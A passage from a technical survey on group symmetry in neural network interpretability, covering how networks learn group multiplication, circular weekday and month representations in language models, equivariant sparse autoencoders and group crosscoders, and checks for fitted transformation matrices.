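Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network turns $a$ and $b$ into matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them, and scores each $c$ by

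$$\operatorname{tr}\bigl(\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c^{-1})\bigr) = \chi_\rho(abc^{-1}).$$

A character is largest at the identity, so the correct $c$ gets the highest score. For addition modulo $n$, where $\rho$ rotates the plane with frequency $k$, the score is $2\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/n)$, which is largest at $c = a+b$.

Their main example was a network with one hidden layer, trained on S5, the group of all 120 permutations of five items. S5 has irreducible representations of dimension 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The logits had a correlation of 0.767 with the character of the standard representation, which is four-dimensional, and 0.509 with that of the sign representation, which is 1 for even permutations and $-1$ for odd ones. The logits did not correlate with the characters of the other representations. The two characters explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and using them in place of the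 real logits reduced the test loss by 70%.

The hidden layer had 119 neurons for the standard representation, seven for the sign, and two that never fired. After a change of coordinates, Chughtai and colleagues could read the matrices $\rho(ab)$ from the activations with a mean squared error below $10^{-8}$. The $\rho(ab)$ components made up 11.3% of the variance in the standard neurons, compared with 39.6% for the components that depend on $a$ alone and 37.1% for those that depend on $b$ alone. Removing the $\rho(ab)$ components raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing, while removing the components for $a$ and $b$ did not change the loss.

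Here the matrix $\rho(ab)$ is part of the activation and doesn't act on it, but the group still acts on the matrix. Replacing $a$ with $ga$ changes $\rho(ab)$ to $\rho(g)\rho(ab)$, which multiplies each of its four columns by $\rho(g)$. The 16 entries therefore form four copies of the standard representation, and by Schur's lemma the split into columns is only one of many ways to separate those copies. Nobody fitted this action to the activations as a whole.

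#### The rival account by cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and reached a different conclusion. A *coset* of a subgroup $H$ is the set of all products $gh$ with $h$ in $H$ and $g$ fixed. For example, the permutations that put item 1 in position 5 form a coset. The hidden neurons receive separate inputs from $a$ and $b$. They found that these inputs take only a few distinct values and are constant on the cosets of some subgroup.

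One such neuron tests whether the combined permutation moves item 1 to position 5. One input depends on where the first permutation moves item 1, and the other on which position the second permutation moves to position 5. Each input takes one of the values $4, 2, 0, -2, -4$, and the two cancel exactly when these positions match. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of item and position, identify every permutation in S5.

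In 128 networks trained on S5 and 100 trained on S6, restricting the inputs to cosets reduced their variance for more than 99.2% of neurons, and in most cases left almost none. Removing the remaining neurons didn't affect accuracy in 126 of the S5 networks. Stander and colleagues then altered the S5 networks to test the mechanism:

| Change | Mean accuracy | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | $2.0\times10^{-6}$ |
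| Swap the embeddings of $a$ and $b$ | 1% | 4.76 |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs | 100% | $2.0\times10^{-6}$ |
| Reverse the sign of the input from $a$ only | 0% | 22.4 |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | $3.7\times10^{-13}$ |

A ReLU neuron outputs zero both when its inputs cancel and when their sum is negative, but the absolute value is zero only when they cancel. The improvement in the last row therefore makes sense if cancellation is the signal, but the matrix multiplication account doesn't predict it. Stander and colleagues found no matrix multiplication in the weights except for the one-dimensional sign representation. They attribute the match with characters to the number of cosets that $ab$ and $c$ share, which correlates with the character.

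#### How the two accounts fit together

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that explains both sets of observations. The input that a neuron receives from $x$ has the form

$$b^\top\rho(x)\,a,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are now fixed vectors and $b$ belongs to a finite set that $\rho$ permutes. For the standard representation of S5, the set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Since $b^\top\rho(x)$ is always one of these five vectors, the input takes at most five values and is constant on cosets. It is also a combination of entries of $\rho(x)$, so a projection onto irreducible representations finds only $\rho$.

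To test the explanation, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that uses it to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. The program ran three times faster than trying every input, and it proved at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the S5 networks. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful bound. The other S5 networks may contain something the explanation misses, or may follow it less precisely. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) describes this work as unifying the two accounts.

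In this dispute, the share of variance in each irreducible representation was correct from the start but did not determine the mechanism. The same measurement on another learned matrix may not determine its mechanism either.

#### Why training leads to irreducible representations

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* that training produces this structure in a simplified network. The network has one hidden layer, uses squaring instead of ReLU as its activation function, and trains on the complete multiplication table. Training first adjusts the directions of the weight vectors while the outputs stay close to zero, then adjusts only the overall scale of each neuron.

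Each neuron has three weight vectors, one for each of the two inputs and one for the output. Each vector has one entry per group element, so it is a function on the group and can be split into components for the irreducible representations. He et al. show that, for an approximation of the loss that is accurate when outputs are small, almost every random start leads each neuron to a single irreducible representation and its complex conjugate. The coefficients of that representation form a matrix of rank one, so each weight vector is, up to scale, the real part of $u^\top\rho(g)v$ for some vectors $u$ and $v$, which is the form Wu et al. observed. Their theorem doesn't explain the cosets, because it doesn't restrict $u$ or $v$ to a finite set.

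The proof treats training as climbing an energy function on a sphere. Every stationary point with more than one representation, or with higher rank, has a direction in which the energy still rises, and training from a random start almost never ends at such a point. In experiments on a non-commutative group with 21 elements, the 20 strongest neurons each had weight in only one representation and its conjugate, which is consistent with the proof.

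For commutative groups with an odd number of elements, He and colleagues also prove that all nontrivial representations are equally likely and that a wide network gives the right answer for every pair. Its logits are largest at the correct answer, with smaller peaks at $a^2$ and $b^2$. For other groups, the proof assumes this accuracy, and experiments support the assumption.

The two studies differ on which representations networks learn most often. On S4, He and colleagues found that neurons learned larger representations more often, because random weights start with more of their length in the larger components. Among 50 ReLU networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained on S5, the one-dimensional sign and four-dimensional standard representations were the most common, and the six-dimensional one never appeared. The studies used different activation functions, training data and regularization,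 and the first counted neurons while the second counted networks, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the conflicting results.

All these analyses compare weights or activations with reference matrices, which are worth checking too. *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026) lists three checks for S5 and other groups: the squared dimensions of the irreducible representations must sum to the size of the group, each matrix must be unitary, and $\rho(g)\rho(h)$ must equal $\rho(gh)$ for all pairs. The largest error in that paper was $3.2\times10^{-14}$.

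### Days and months in language models

In language models, which aren't trained on a group's multiplication table, activations for days and months often lie in order around a circle. This looks like a plane on which a cyclic group acts by rotation, with "one day later" as the generator for days. However, most of the evidence is for the circular shape, not for a matrix that moves activations around it.

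Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the circles with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors with similar directions and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. This gave circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, and for days and months in Mistral 7B. They intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and report that the models use them for problems such as adding days to a weekday, but they did not fit a group action.

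Engels and colleagues call these features "irreducible" in a statistical sense. A feature is reducible under their definition if one can rotate its coordinates so that it splits into independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. This can differ from the group-theoretic meaning. For example, a round Gaussian cloud in the plane is reducible in their sense because it splits into two independent coordinates, but the group of rotations acts irreducibly on that plane.

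#### What a fit to seven points can show

Suppose we average the activations for each day of the week and fit a matrix that sends each average to the next, and the last back to the first. Some matrix does this perfectly for any seven linearly independent vectors, in any order, and it satisfies $M^7 = I$ on their span. We therefore learn nothing about the model from a perfect fit. Restricting the matrix to the plane of the circle makes the fit a test, because a 2 by 2 matrix has only four entries and must match 14 numbers.

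A stricter test uses many sentences, replaces "Monday" with "Tuesday" in each, and checks the matrix on sentences left out of the fit.

#### Deriving the circle from the statistics of text

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces the circles to how often words appear near each other. Suppose that, after adjusting for how common each month is, how often two months occur together depends only on the time between them. The table of these adjusted frequencies is then *circulant*, meaning each row is the previous one shifted by one place. A circulant matrix commutes with the cyclic shift, so its eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves around the year, and each sine shares an eigenvalue with a cosine. Each of these pairs spans a plane that the cyclic group rotates.

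Simple word-embedding models learn the leading eigenvectors of this table. If the association between months falls off exponentially with time, on a scale $\sigma$, the wave that completes $n$ cycles per year has amplitude

$$a_n \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}}.$$

The slowest wave is the strongest, so plotting the first two principal components gives a circle. This ideal geometry has an exact group action, in which moving forward by one month rotates the $n$th plane by $30n$ degrees.

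Karkada and colleagues compared the predicted shapes with those in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of a large language model, and found close agreement. They did not fit a transformation matrix. The circle of months remained in word embeddings of moderate dimension even after they removed every sentence in which two months occur together, because many other words also vary with the season.

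In *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization*, Du, He and Su (2026) analyze the training objective using an idealized model that treats the last-layer activations and the output weights as free variables of limited size. They prove that if the correct next-word probabilities shift cyclically with the day in the prompt, the best solution has circulant *Gram matrices* (tables of inner products between vectors). In Mistral-7B, the Gram matrix of the output weights for cyclic words was approximately circulant.

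If the inner products of the vectors for the seven days of the week depend only on the number of days between them, then mapping each vector to the next day's preserves every inner product. This map extends to an orthogonal matrix on their span whose seventh power is the identity. We can therefore test for an orthogonal action on the seven vectors by checking whether their Gram matrix is circulant, without fitting a matrix.

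A circulant Gram matrix doesn't prove that there is a circle. Du and colleagues also show that if the words are fully interchangeable, their output weights form a simplex, in which all vectors are equally far apart. Its Gram matrix is circulant too. With seven days, the simplex has equal variance in all six dimensions it spans, and for any order of the days, projecting onto some plane gives a regular heptagon in that order. A circle is informative when it stands out in the leading principal components, but much less so when someone has searched for the plane.

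#### Seven states or a continuous ring

If the circle of weekdays were continuous, a point between Monday and Tuesday should represent something like late Monday. Engels and colleagues reported that times of day shift the activations in this way. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL and found seven separate states instead.

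In Llama, the time of day moved the weekday's activation around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Almost all (99.8%) of the variation with the hour lay outside the plane of the circle. When Gupta and colleagues moved an activation along the circle toward the next day, the model's predicted hour hardly changed. Moving it in the direction outside the circle that separates late from early hours changed the prediction by one to two hours. Steering around the circle at an early layer also changed activations in later layers, slowly near each day and quickly between days.

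These results support fitting a matrix $M$ with $M^7 = I$, but not a continuous family $\exp(tL)$, because fractional values of $t$ lead to activations that ordinary text doesn't seem to produce. The finite rotation is still approximate, since rotating a day by 51.4 degrees, one seventh of a full turn, can miss the next day by up to 8 degrees.

Gupta and colleagues also nearly ran this test on many sentences, but they didn't fit a matrix. They took 49,678 excerpts from web text that end in a weekday and replaced that day with each of the other six. Different contexts shifted all seven activations together without rotating them around the circle, so a plain rotation might fail to predict the next day's activation. If the activation is $c + w_j$, with $c$ for the context and $w_j$ for the day, the next day's activation is $c + w_{j+1}$, but a rotation that sends $w_j$ to $w_{j+1}$ also turns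 any part of $c$ that lies in the plane of rotation. The prediction works only if $c$ has no part in that plane or is subtracted first.

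## Separating features from transformations with sparse dictionaries

A transformation matrix determines the subspace spanned by all the rotating planes of one kind, but it does not distinguish between planes within that subspace. A sparse dictionary can, because sparsity favors directions that are active on few inputs. The usual tool is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), which Engels and colleagues used to find the circles of weekdays and months. Its encoder $E$ computes the coefficients $z$, called latents, and its decoder sums the dictionary vectors weighted by these latents, $D(z) = \sum_i z_iD_i$. Its training does not account for rotations, so an SAE may learn a separate dictionary vector for every orientation of the same feature.

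### Why a feature gets many copies

Researchers first noticed such copies in single neurons. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes families of neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that detect the same thing in different orientations. One family has ten curve detectors. When an image that activates one of them is rotated, others respond instead, so a rotation roughly permutes the ten values, much as in the four-neuron example. In other families, the neurons detect the same thing at different scales, in different hues or mirrored. These families match group theory only loosely, because some lack a member and in others one neuron has slightly different connections, so no permutation matrix describes the change in their values exactly.

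The number of copies depends on the feature's symmetry. If $k$ of the transformations in a group $G$ leave a feature unchanged, it has $|G|/k$ distinct copies. Line detectors are unchanged by a 180-degree rotation, and detectors of hatched texture by a 90-degree rotation. InceptionV1 also has neurons that detect one hue next to its opposite. Rotating such a pattern by 180 degrees swaps the two hues, so rotating it and then swapping the hues leaves it unchanged.

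An SAE has its own reason to make copies, which the four edge neurons illustrate. Suppose each image contains one edge in one of the four orientations. A dictionary with one vector per orientation then needs four vectors and uses only one at a time. The irreducible parts from the previous section also span the space, but they take three vectors to describe a single edge:

$$(1,0,0,0) = \tfrac14(1,1,1,1) + \tfrac14(1,-1,1,-1) + \tfrac12(1,0,-1,0).$$

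With dictionary vectors of unit length, the three coefficients are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.71, which add up to 1.71 instead of 1. SAE coefficients usually can't be negative, so this dictionary also needs the opposites of several vectors, bringing the total to seven. SAEs enforce sparsity by limiting the number of non-zero latents or by penalizing their sum, and both rules favor the four copies. A sparsity rule therefore doesn't select the decomposition that best suits the group.

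Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) found evidence of orientation-specific features in pretrained vision transformers. In *IRIS*, they showed the models striped patterns in 36 orientations and recorded the latents of SAEs trained on natural images. The orientation-selective latents typically fell to half their peak response 15 to 40 degrees away from their preferred orientation. Stripes look the same after a half turn, so about three to six such latents would cover every orientation. Because these measurements describe one latent at a time, they don't establish that latents with different preferred orientations are otherwise copies of each other.

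The features an SAE learns depend partly on its random initialization. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B from different random starts, had only 30% of their features in common. Copies of a feature in different orientations make this ambiguity worse. If a dictionary is too small to hold every orientation of every feature, it has to merge some of them, and the data may not favor one way of merging them over another.

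### Group crosscoders

Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, keeps the copies and learns how they are related. The encoder receives only the activation of the untransformed image. The decoder has to predict the activations of all the transformed versions from the same latents:

$$z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W\psi(x) + b), \qquad \psi(gx) \approx \sum_i z_i(x)\,D_i^{(g)} + b^{(g)} \quad\text{for every } g \text{ in } G.$$

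Each dictionary vector consists of $|G|$ blocks, and block $D_i^{(g)}$ is the direction of feature $i$ after transformation $g$. Training minimizes the squared error over all blocks plus a penalty on the product of each latent and the length of its dictionary vector.

If a single matrix per transformation predicted every activation, we would expect $D_i^{(g)} = \rho(g)D_i^{(e)}$ for every feature. The crosscoder doesn't impose this constraint, so it can describe features whose changes no shared matrix predicts, but its blocks aren't guaranteed to satisfy the group's relations.

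Comparing a feature's blocks reveals its symmetry. For an edge feature in the four-neuron layer, the blocks for successive quarter turns are $(1,0,0,0)$, $(0,1,0,0)$, $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,0,1)$, so the cosine similarity between any two is zero. For a line that looks the same after a half turn, the first and third blocks are equal, and so are the second and fourth. For an invariant feature, all four blocks are equal.

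Gorton trained the crosscoder on mixed3b, the fifth layer of InceptionV1, using 16 rotations in steps of 22.5 degrees and 16 reflections. (Gorton calls this group $D_{32}$ after its 32 elements. It is D16 in the convention that calls the eight-element group D4.) Gorton sampled activations at ten positions in each ImageNet photograph, favoring strong activations and staying within a circle to avoid edge effects, and then tracked each position to its new place in the transformed images.

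In the learned dictionary, the blocks of a curve feature matched only after a full rotation. A line feature also matched itself after 180 degrees, as expected from the neurons Olah and colleagues described.

To find features that are copies of each other, Gorton rearranged one feature's blocks according to each group element and took the highest cosine similarity with the other feature. A map based on this measure showed separate clusters, many corresponding to families known from the study of single neurons. An ordinary SAE on the same layer gave less distinct clusters, but its map used plain cosine similarity, which can't match a curve with its rotated copy. Some of the crosscoder's improvement may therefore come from the similarity measure rather than the dictionary.

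Group crosscoders also do not reduce the number of latents. A curve that faces up and one that faces left produce different activations, and nothing constrains the encoder to represent them with the same latent, so they can still get separate ones. The method identifies which latents belong together after training.

### An invariant encoder and a learned matrix

Erdogan and Lucic try to avoid the copies altogether. In their equivariant SAE, all members of an orbit should get the same latents, from which the decoder reconstructs the activation of the canonical input $x$. The matrices $M$ for the quarter turn and $R$ for the flip, which they fit separately as described earlier, then restore the orientation:

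$$D\bigl(E(\psi(r^pf^qx))\bigr) \approx \psi(x), \qquad M^pR^q\,D\bigl(E(\psi(r^pf^qx))\bigr) \approx \psi(r^pf^qx).$$

They compare three ways of training the encoder and decoder. The *canonical* loss asks for the canonical activation directly, whichever member of the orbit goes in:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{can}} = \|\psi(x) - D(E(\psi(gx)))\|^2.$$

The other two reconstruct only canonical inputs and add a separate term for invariance, applied either to the latents or to the decoder's output:

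$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{lat}} = \|\psi(x) - D(E(\psi(x)))\|^2 + \lambda\,\|E(\psi(x)) - E(\psi(gx))\|^2,$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} = \|\psi(x) - D(E(\psi(x)))\|^2 + \lambda\,\|D(E(\psi(x))) - D(E(\psi(gx)))\|^2.$$

Transformed inputs train only the encoder under $\mathcal{L}_{\text{lat}}$, but also train the dictionary under $\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$. Unless the dictionary vectors have a fixed length, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{lat}}$ can fall without any gain in invariance, because the latents can shrink while the dictionary vectors grow to compensate. This rescaling doesn't affect $\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$, but $\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$ can be low even when two members of an orbit use different latents, as long as the resulting sums of dictionary vectors agree.

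The encoder needs more than one linear layer, because a linear measurement $w^\top\psi(x)$ is constant on a whole orbit only if it does not depend on any part of the activation that the group changes. In the four-neuron layer, only the sum of the four values remains. The encoder has two linear layers with a ReLU between them, followed by a TopK step that keeps only the $K$ largest latents. In the first version of the work, only the equivariant SAEs had this larger encoder, which made the comparison with ordinary SAEs hard to interpret. The 2026 version uses it for both.

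### Recovering features that are known

The first test uses artificial activations with 16 dimensions. Each activation is a sum of a few known feature directions $v_i$ from a set of 8, 16, 18 or 32, and a known matrix of order 4 transforms the activations. Erdogan and Lucic compared the equivariant SAE with group crosscoders and two kinds of ordinary SAE, a "vanilla" TopK SAE and an "archetypal" SAE, whose dictionary vectors must be weighted averages of actual activations. Each ordinary SAE came in a narrow version with as many latents as the equivariant SAE and a wide version with four times as many.

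The equivariant SAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately, but with more features they matched the true directions better and were better at detecting which features were active. This held for groups of order 8, 16 and 32. Erdogan and Lucic suggest that the other SAEs lower their error by using dictionary vectors that match no true feature but help reconstruct several unrelated inputs.

This test suits the equivariant SAE, since the artificial activations follow exactly the rule it assumes. The number of features also means something different for the two kinds of model. Eight features in four orientations can give an ordinary SAE up to 32 directions to learn in 16 dimensions, so even the case described as having spare room can have more directions than dimensions. The score for matching directions uses only the canonical ones, so a narrow ordinary SAE would lose points if it learned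 some features perfectly but in another orientation. The useful result is that reconstruction error ranked the models wrongly, which could be checked because the true features were known.

### The shape-probing tasks

For the next test, Erdogan and Lucic made images with one shape in each quadrant, drawn from a set of eight. Six of the shapes have four distinct orientations under quarter turns, and the other two shapes have only two. A dictionary with one vector for every shape, position and orientation would need 112 vectors, while one with only the canonical orientation of each shape in each position would need 32.

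They wrote 180 yes-or-no questions about these images. Eight ask whether a shape is present, 28 add its orientation, 32 add its position, and 112 add both. For each question, they selected the latents that differed most between "yes" and "no" images, reconstructed the activation from those latents alone, and trained a classifier made of decision trees on the reconstruction. Because most answers are "no" (97% for the most specific questions), they report F1 scores, which combine the share of "yes" cases found with the share of "yes" predictions that are correct.

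The table gives the results for SAEs with $K = 8$ when the probe could use eight selected latents. The scores are averages over three base networks (the two small autoencoders and the vision transformer) and three random starts.

| Group and question | Vanilla, narrow | Vanilla, wide | Best equivariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4, shape | 0.779 | 0.773 | 0.840 |
| C4, shape and orientation | 0.747 | 0.728 | 0.865 |
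| C4, shape and position | 0.539 | 0.494 | 0.615 |
| C4, all three | 0.602 | 0.563 | 0.699 |
| D4, shape | 0.805 | 0.780 | 0.849 |
| D4, shape and orientation | 0.521 | 0.485 | 0.821 |
| D4, shape and position | 0.507 | 0.494 | 0.542 |
| D4, all three | 0.373 | 0.353 | 0.578 |

The three training losses gave similar scores, and none was best throughout. An equivariant SAE scored highest in 79 of the 80 comparisons, which cover both values of $K$ (4 and 8), both groups, five numbers of selected latents and four kinds of question. The exception was questions about shape and position under D4 with $K = 8$ and 16 selected latents, where the wide vanilla SAE scored 0.639 and the best equivariant SAE scored 0.599.

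That exception may partly reflect the limit on latents. A wide SAE that uses separate latents for different orientations of one shape needs several of them for a question that ignores orientation. Increasing the number of selected latents from eight to 16 raised the wide SAE's score by 0.145 and the best equivariant SAE's by 0.057. With a higher limit, the wide SAE might catch up on other questions.

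### Where the probe gets the orientation

The largest gains in the table are for questions about orientation, even though the method's encoder is supposed to discard orientation. This is because the last step restores the activation of a transformed image by multiplying by $M^pR^q$, using values of $p$ and $q$ that the researcher knows from having transformed the image. The probes for the equivariant SAE use reconstructions made with this multiplication, which therefore contain information about which power was applied. An ordinary SAE has no such step, so any information about orientation in its reconstructions has to come from the activation.

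The scores support this. If all four shapes turn with the image and the probe has access to the rotation, then detecting an L in a given orientation only requires detecting an L in images with the matching rotation and answering "no" for all the others. The F1 score should then be the same with or without orientation. With $K=8$, C4 and a single selected latent, the equivariant SAE trained with $\mathcal{L}_{\text{lat}}$ scored 0.465 on shape alone and 0.465 on shape and orientation together. The narrow vanilla SAE scored 0.343 and 0.081. One latent can hardly indicate both a shape and its orientation, so the equivariant SAE's probe almost certainly got the orientation from the matrix.

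Erdogan and Lucic's earlier version supports the same conclusion. Probes that used the invariant latents without the matrix did worse on questions whose answers change when the image rotates.

A fairer test would give the probes for every SAE the values of $p$ and $q$ as extra inputs. Until someone runs that test, the questions about shape alone are the best guide, because knowing the rotation doesn't help to answer them. On these questions, the equivariant SAE beats the better vanilla SAE by 0.06 under C4 and 0.04 under D4. These gains are real but far smaller than the 0.30 gain for shape and orientation under D4.

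The same issue arises when someone applies an equivariant SAE to an image whose rotation they don't know. They could try every $M^pR^q$ and keep the one whose reconstruction is closest to the activation. This takes just eight attempts for D4, but it works only if the transformation changes the activation by more than the SAE's reconstruction error. The vision transformer's activations barely change under rotation, so the right $p$ and $q$ may be impossible to identify.

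Invariance is also a risk when the discarded change matters. Balogh (2026), in *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders*, calls a change that barely moves the latents a blind spot, and treats exact invariance as the extreme case. The examples are text edits such as changing "3 doses" to "8 doses" or adding a negation. Balogh wants the encoder to respond to these edits, and adds a penalty when the latents respond much more to some edits than to others. In GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, the penalty raised the average response to the fifth of edits with the weakest responses, and hardly changed the reconstruction error on ordinary text.

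The two aims are compatible if orientation is stored somewhere else. The equivariant SAE stores it in $p$ and $q$, which come from the researcher, not from the network's activations. Its latents can describe what a network represents apart from orientation, but can't show that the network represents orientation.

### Galaxies, blood cells and the cost in reconstruction

Erdogan and Lucic also tested the method on their galaxy model, trained on about a million images, and their blood-cell model, trained on more than 380,000. They used logistic regression to sort the galaxies into four classes and the cells into 18. Turning or flipping a cell doesn't change its type, so knowing $p$ and $q$ should not help here.

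They report that the equivariant SAEs' features were again more useful for probing, which makes these tests better evidence for the method than the orientation questions. But they don't recommend SAEs as classifiers, since probes on the original activations often did even better.

The gain in usefulness often came with worse reconstruction. The two small autoencoders are exceptions to this trade-off. A possible reason appears when we split the error. With $\hat a$ for the SAE's reconstruction of the canonical activation,

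$$\psi(gx) - \rho(g)\hat a = \bigl[\psi(gx) - \rho(g)\psi(x)\bigr] + \rho(g)\bigl[\psi(x) - \hat a\bigr].$$

The first bracket is the error of the learned matrix. An exactly invariant SAE uses the same $\hat a$ for the whole orbit, so it can do little to correct this error, however large its dictionary. The matrix leaves far more of the variance unexplained for galaxies and blood cells than for the two small networks, as its $R^2$ values show. This error doesn't limit an ordinary SAE, which reconstructs each activation separately.

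This can't be the full explanation, because the equivariant SAEs also reconstructed worse in the artificial test, where the matrix was exact. In that test, the cause must be in the SAE itself, which has to use the same latent to detect a feature in every orientation.

Worse reconstruction may therefore mean either that the SAE has stopped using dictionary vectors that lower the error without matching a feature, or that it has lost something the network uses. The Kempner Institute's *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* argues more generally that plots of reconstruction against sparsity are insufficient for comparing SAEs, because each architecture assumes something about how concepts are arranged and can miss those arranged differently. An equivariant SAE makes a strong assumption about this arrangement. Reconstruction error is still worth reporting, separately for the matrix and for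 the SAE, because errors in the two need different fixes.

### Choosing the canonical input

The method needs one member of each orbit to serve as the canonical input. To test how much this choice matters, Erdogan and Lucic repeated the artificial test with randomly chosen canonical versions and five random starts. The results varied more and were slightly worse on average. With 32 features, the average cosine similarity between learned and true directions was between 0.77 and 0.81 for the three losses. Using the single best latent to detect each feature gave F1 scores between 0.29 and 0.45. Erdogan and Lucic attribute the decline to directions from different orientations being less perpendicular to each other, which makes the features harder to separate.

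A harder case arises when nothing in the image identifies the canonical version. A galaxy has no upright position. Suppose the data set contains each galaxy at an arbitrary angle, and the researcher treats the stored image as canonical. Given a rotated copy, the SAE can't know which of the four rotations was the stored one. If all are equally likely, the output with the lowest expected squared error is their average,

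$$\tfrac14\bigl(I + M + M^2 + M^3\bigr)\,\psi(x),$$

which is the projection $P_{\text{same}}$ from the previous section. Everything that flips or rotates is gone, and multiplying by $M^p$ afterward doesn't bring it back.

An SAE trained in this way would reconstruct poorly but could still predict labels that don't depend on orientation well. The real-world tests show this pattern, so this problem may explain part of the trade-off there. Measuring how much of the reconstruction's variance lies outside the invariant part of the activation would test this. If there is almost none, the equivariant SAE has become an ordinary SAE on the invariant part, and the matrix has almost no effect. The remedy is a rule that picks the canonical version from the image itself, such as turning each galaxy until its brightest quarter is at the top.

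### Separate rotations and larger groups

The equivariant SAE applies one transformation to the whole activation. It can therefore represent a wheel's four orientations with one dictionary vector if the whole image rotates, but not if the wheel rotates beside a face that stays upright. In that case, the canonical images still contain wheels in several orientations, so the dictionary again needs several wheel vectors.

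An older line of work in signal processing lets each feature turn separately. Soh (2020), in *Group Invariant Dictionary Learning*, starts from a known group of matrices and learns a few generating vectors $a_j$. The dictionary consists of all their transformed copies. Each data point is a sum $\sum_j Z_ja_j$, where the matrix $Z_j$ is a weighted combination of group matrices and a penalty keeps the total weight small. For the activation $(0.9, 0.2, 0, 0.1)$ in the four-neuron example, one generating vector $a = (1,0,0,0)$ is enough:

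$$Z = 0.9\,I + 0.2\,M + 0.1\,M^3, \qquad Za = (0.9,\ 0.2,\ 0,\ 0.1).$$

The weights give the strength of the edge in each orientation and add up to 1.2, the size of the penalty. Nobody has to supply $p$, since the solution includes the orientations.

Soh tested the idea on 1,000 artificial signals of length 30, built from shifted copies of a few patterns. The method found the true dictionary in about 30 iterations, while ordinary dictionary learning had not found it after 100. The advantage was greatest when there were few data points or when the data didn't show the full range of shifts. Soh assumes that the matrices are known. For a network's activations, a fitted $M$ could take their place if it satisfies $M^4=I$ closely enough for its powers to form a group.

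Group size limits all these methods. Erdogan and Lucic write every transformation as $g^ph^q$ for two generators $g$ and $h$. This form covers C4 and D4 but not S10. No permutation of ten items has order above 30, so these products give at most 900 of S10's 3.6 million elements. A group crosscoder would need a block for each element of the group. Some of the families that Olah and colleagues found, such as detectors for dogs with short and long snouts, don't correspond to a group.

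A dictionary can't list every transformed copy of a feature when the group is continuous. Ghosh, Low and colleagues (2026), in *Dictionary Learning under Symmetries via Group Representations*, extend Soh's approach to rotations by any angle in two and three dimensions. They split the data into irreducible parts, so that each rotation acts as a block-diagonal matrix, and drop the parts above a chosen frequency to make the problem finite. For rotations of the plane, the set of allowed combinations $Z_j$ has an exact description that a standard convex solver can handle. No comparable description is known for rotations in three dimensions, so they use a somewhat larger set, which appears to be a close approximation in numerical tests.

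## Testing a learned representation

Errors in a fitted matrix carry over to any dictionary built on it, so the matrix should be tested first. Each of five checks, ordered from least to most demanding, catches an error that the others can miss.

### Held-out inputs, one direction at a time

The matrix must first predict activations for held-out inputs. This test catches overfitting, provided that each orbit is entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. But a single $R^2$ for the whole activation can be high even when the matrix completely fails to predict the part that changes under the transformation.

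Suppose a layer outputs two numbers $(u, v)$, and a transformation keeps $u$ and flips the sign of $v$. If four inputs have the activations $(10, 1)$, $(10, -1)$, $(-10, 1)$ and $(-10, -1)$, the variance is 100 along $u$ and 1 along $v$.

| Matrix | Overall $R^2$ | $R^2$ for $u$ | $R^2$ for $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: keep $u$, flip $v$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Identity: keep both | 0.960 | 1 | −3 |
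| Keep $u$, predict zero for $v$ | 0.990 | 1 | 0 |

The identity is off by 2 for every $v$, so its squared error is 4, compared with a total variance of 101. The last matrix scores 0.990 even though it contains no information about the transformation.

Scoring each neuron separately doesn't always reveal the failure. If the two neurons report $(u+v)/\sqrt2$ and $(u-v)/\sqrt2$, the identity scores 0.960 on both. A better method looks for the worst direction. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance of the true transformed activations and $E$ the average of $ee^\top$, where $e$ is the prediction error. The unexplained share along a direction $w$ is

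$$\frac{w^\top E\, w}{w^\top \Sigma\, w},$$

and its largest value is the largest eigenvalue of $\Sigma^{-1}E$. For the identity in the example, the eigenvalues are 0 and 4 for either pair of neurons, which gives back the scores 1 and −3. In a real layer, directions with very little variance give unreliable values. It is safer to pick the directions on half of the held-out inputs and score them on the other half.

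### Products that the fit never used

Matrices that predict single transformations well can still predict poorly when multiplied together. To test for this in D4, one can fit matrices to the quarter turn and the flip, then use their products to predict the other transformations. One should then compare each product with a matrix fitted directly to the same combined transformation. If the direct fit predicts well but the product does not, the matrices violate the group law. If both predict poorly, the combined change may not be linear.

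The loss that Erdogan and Lucic use for C4 already includes every power of $M$, so this test would require leaving one power out of training. The identity baseline is still needed, because identity matrices compose perfectly.

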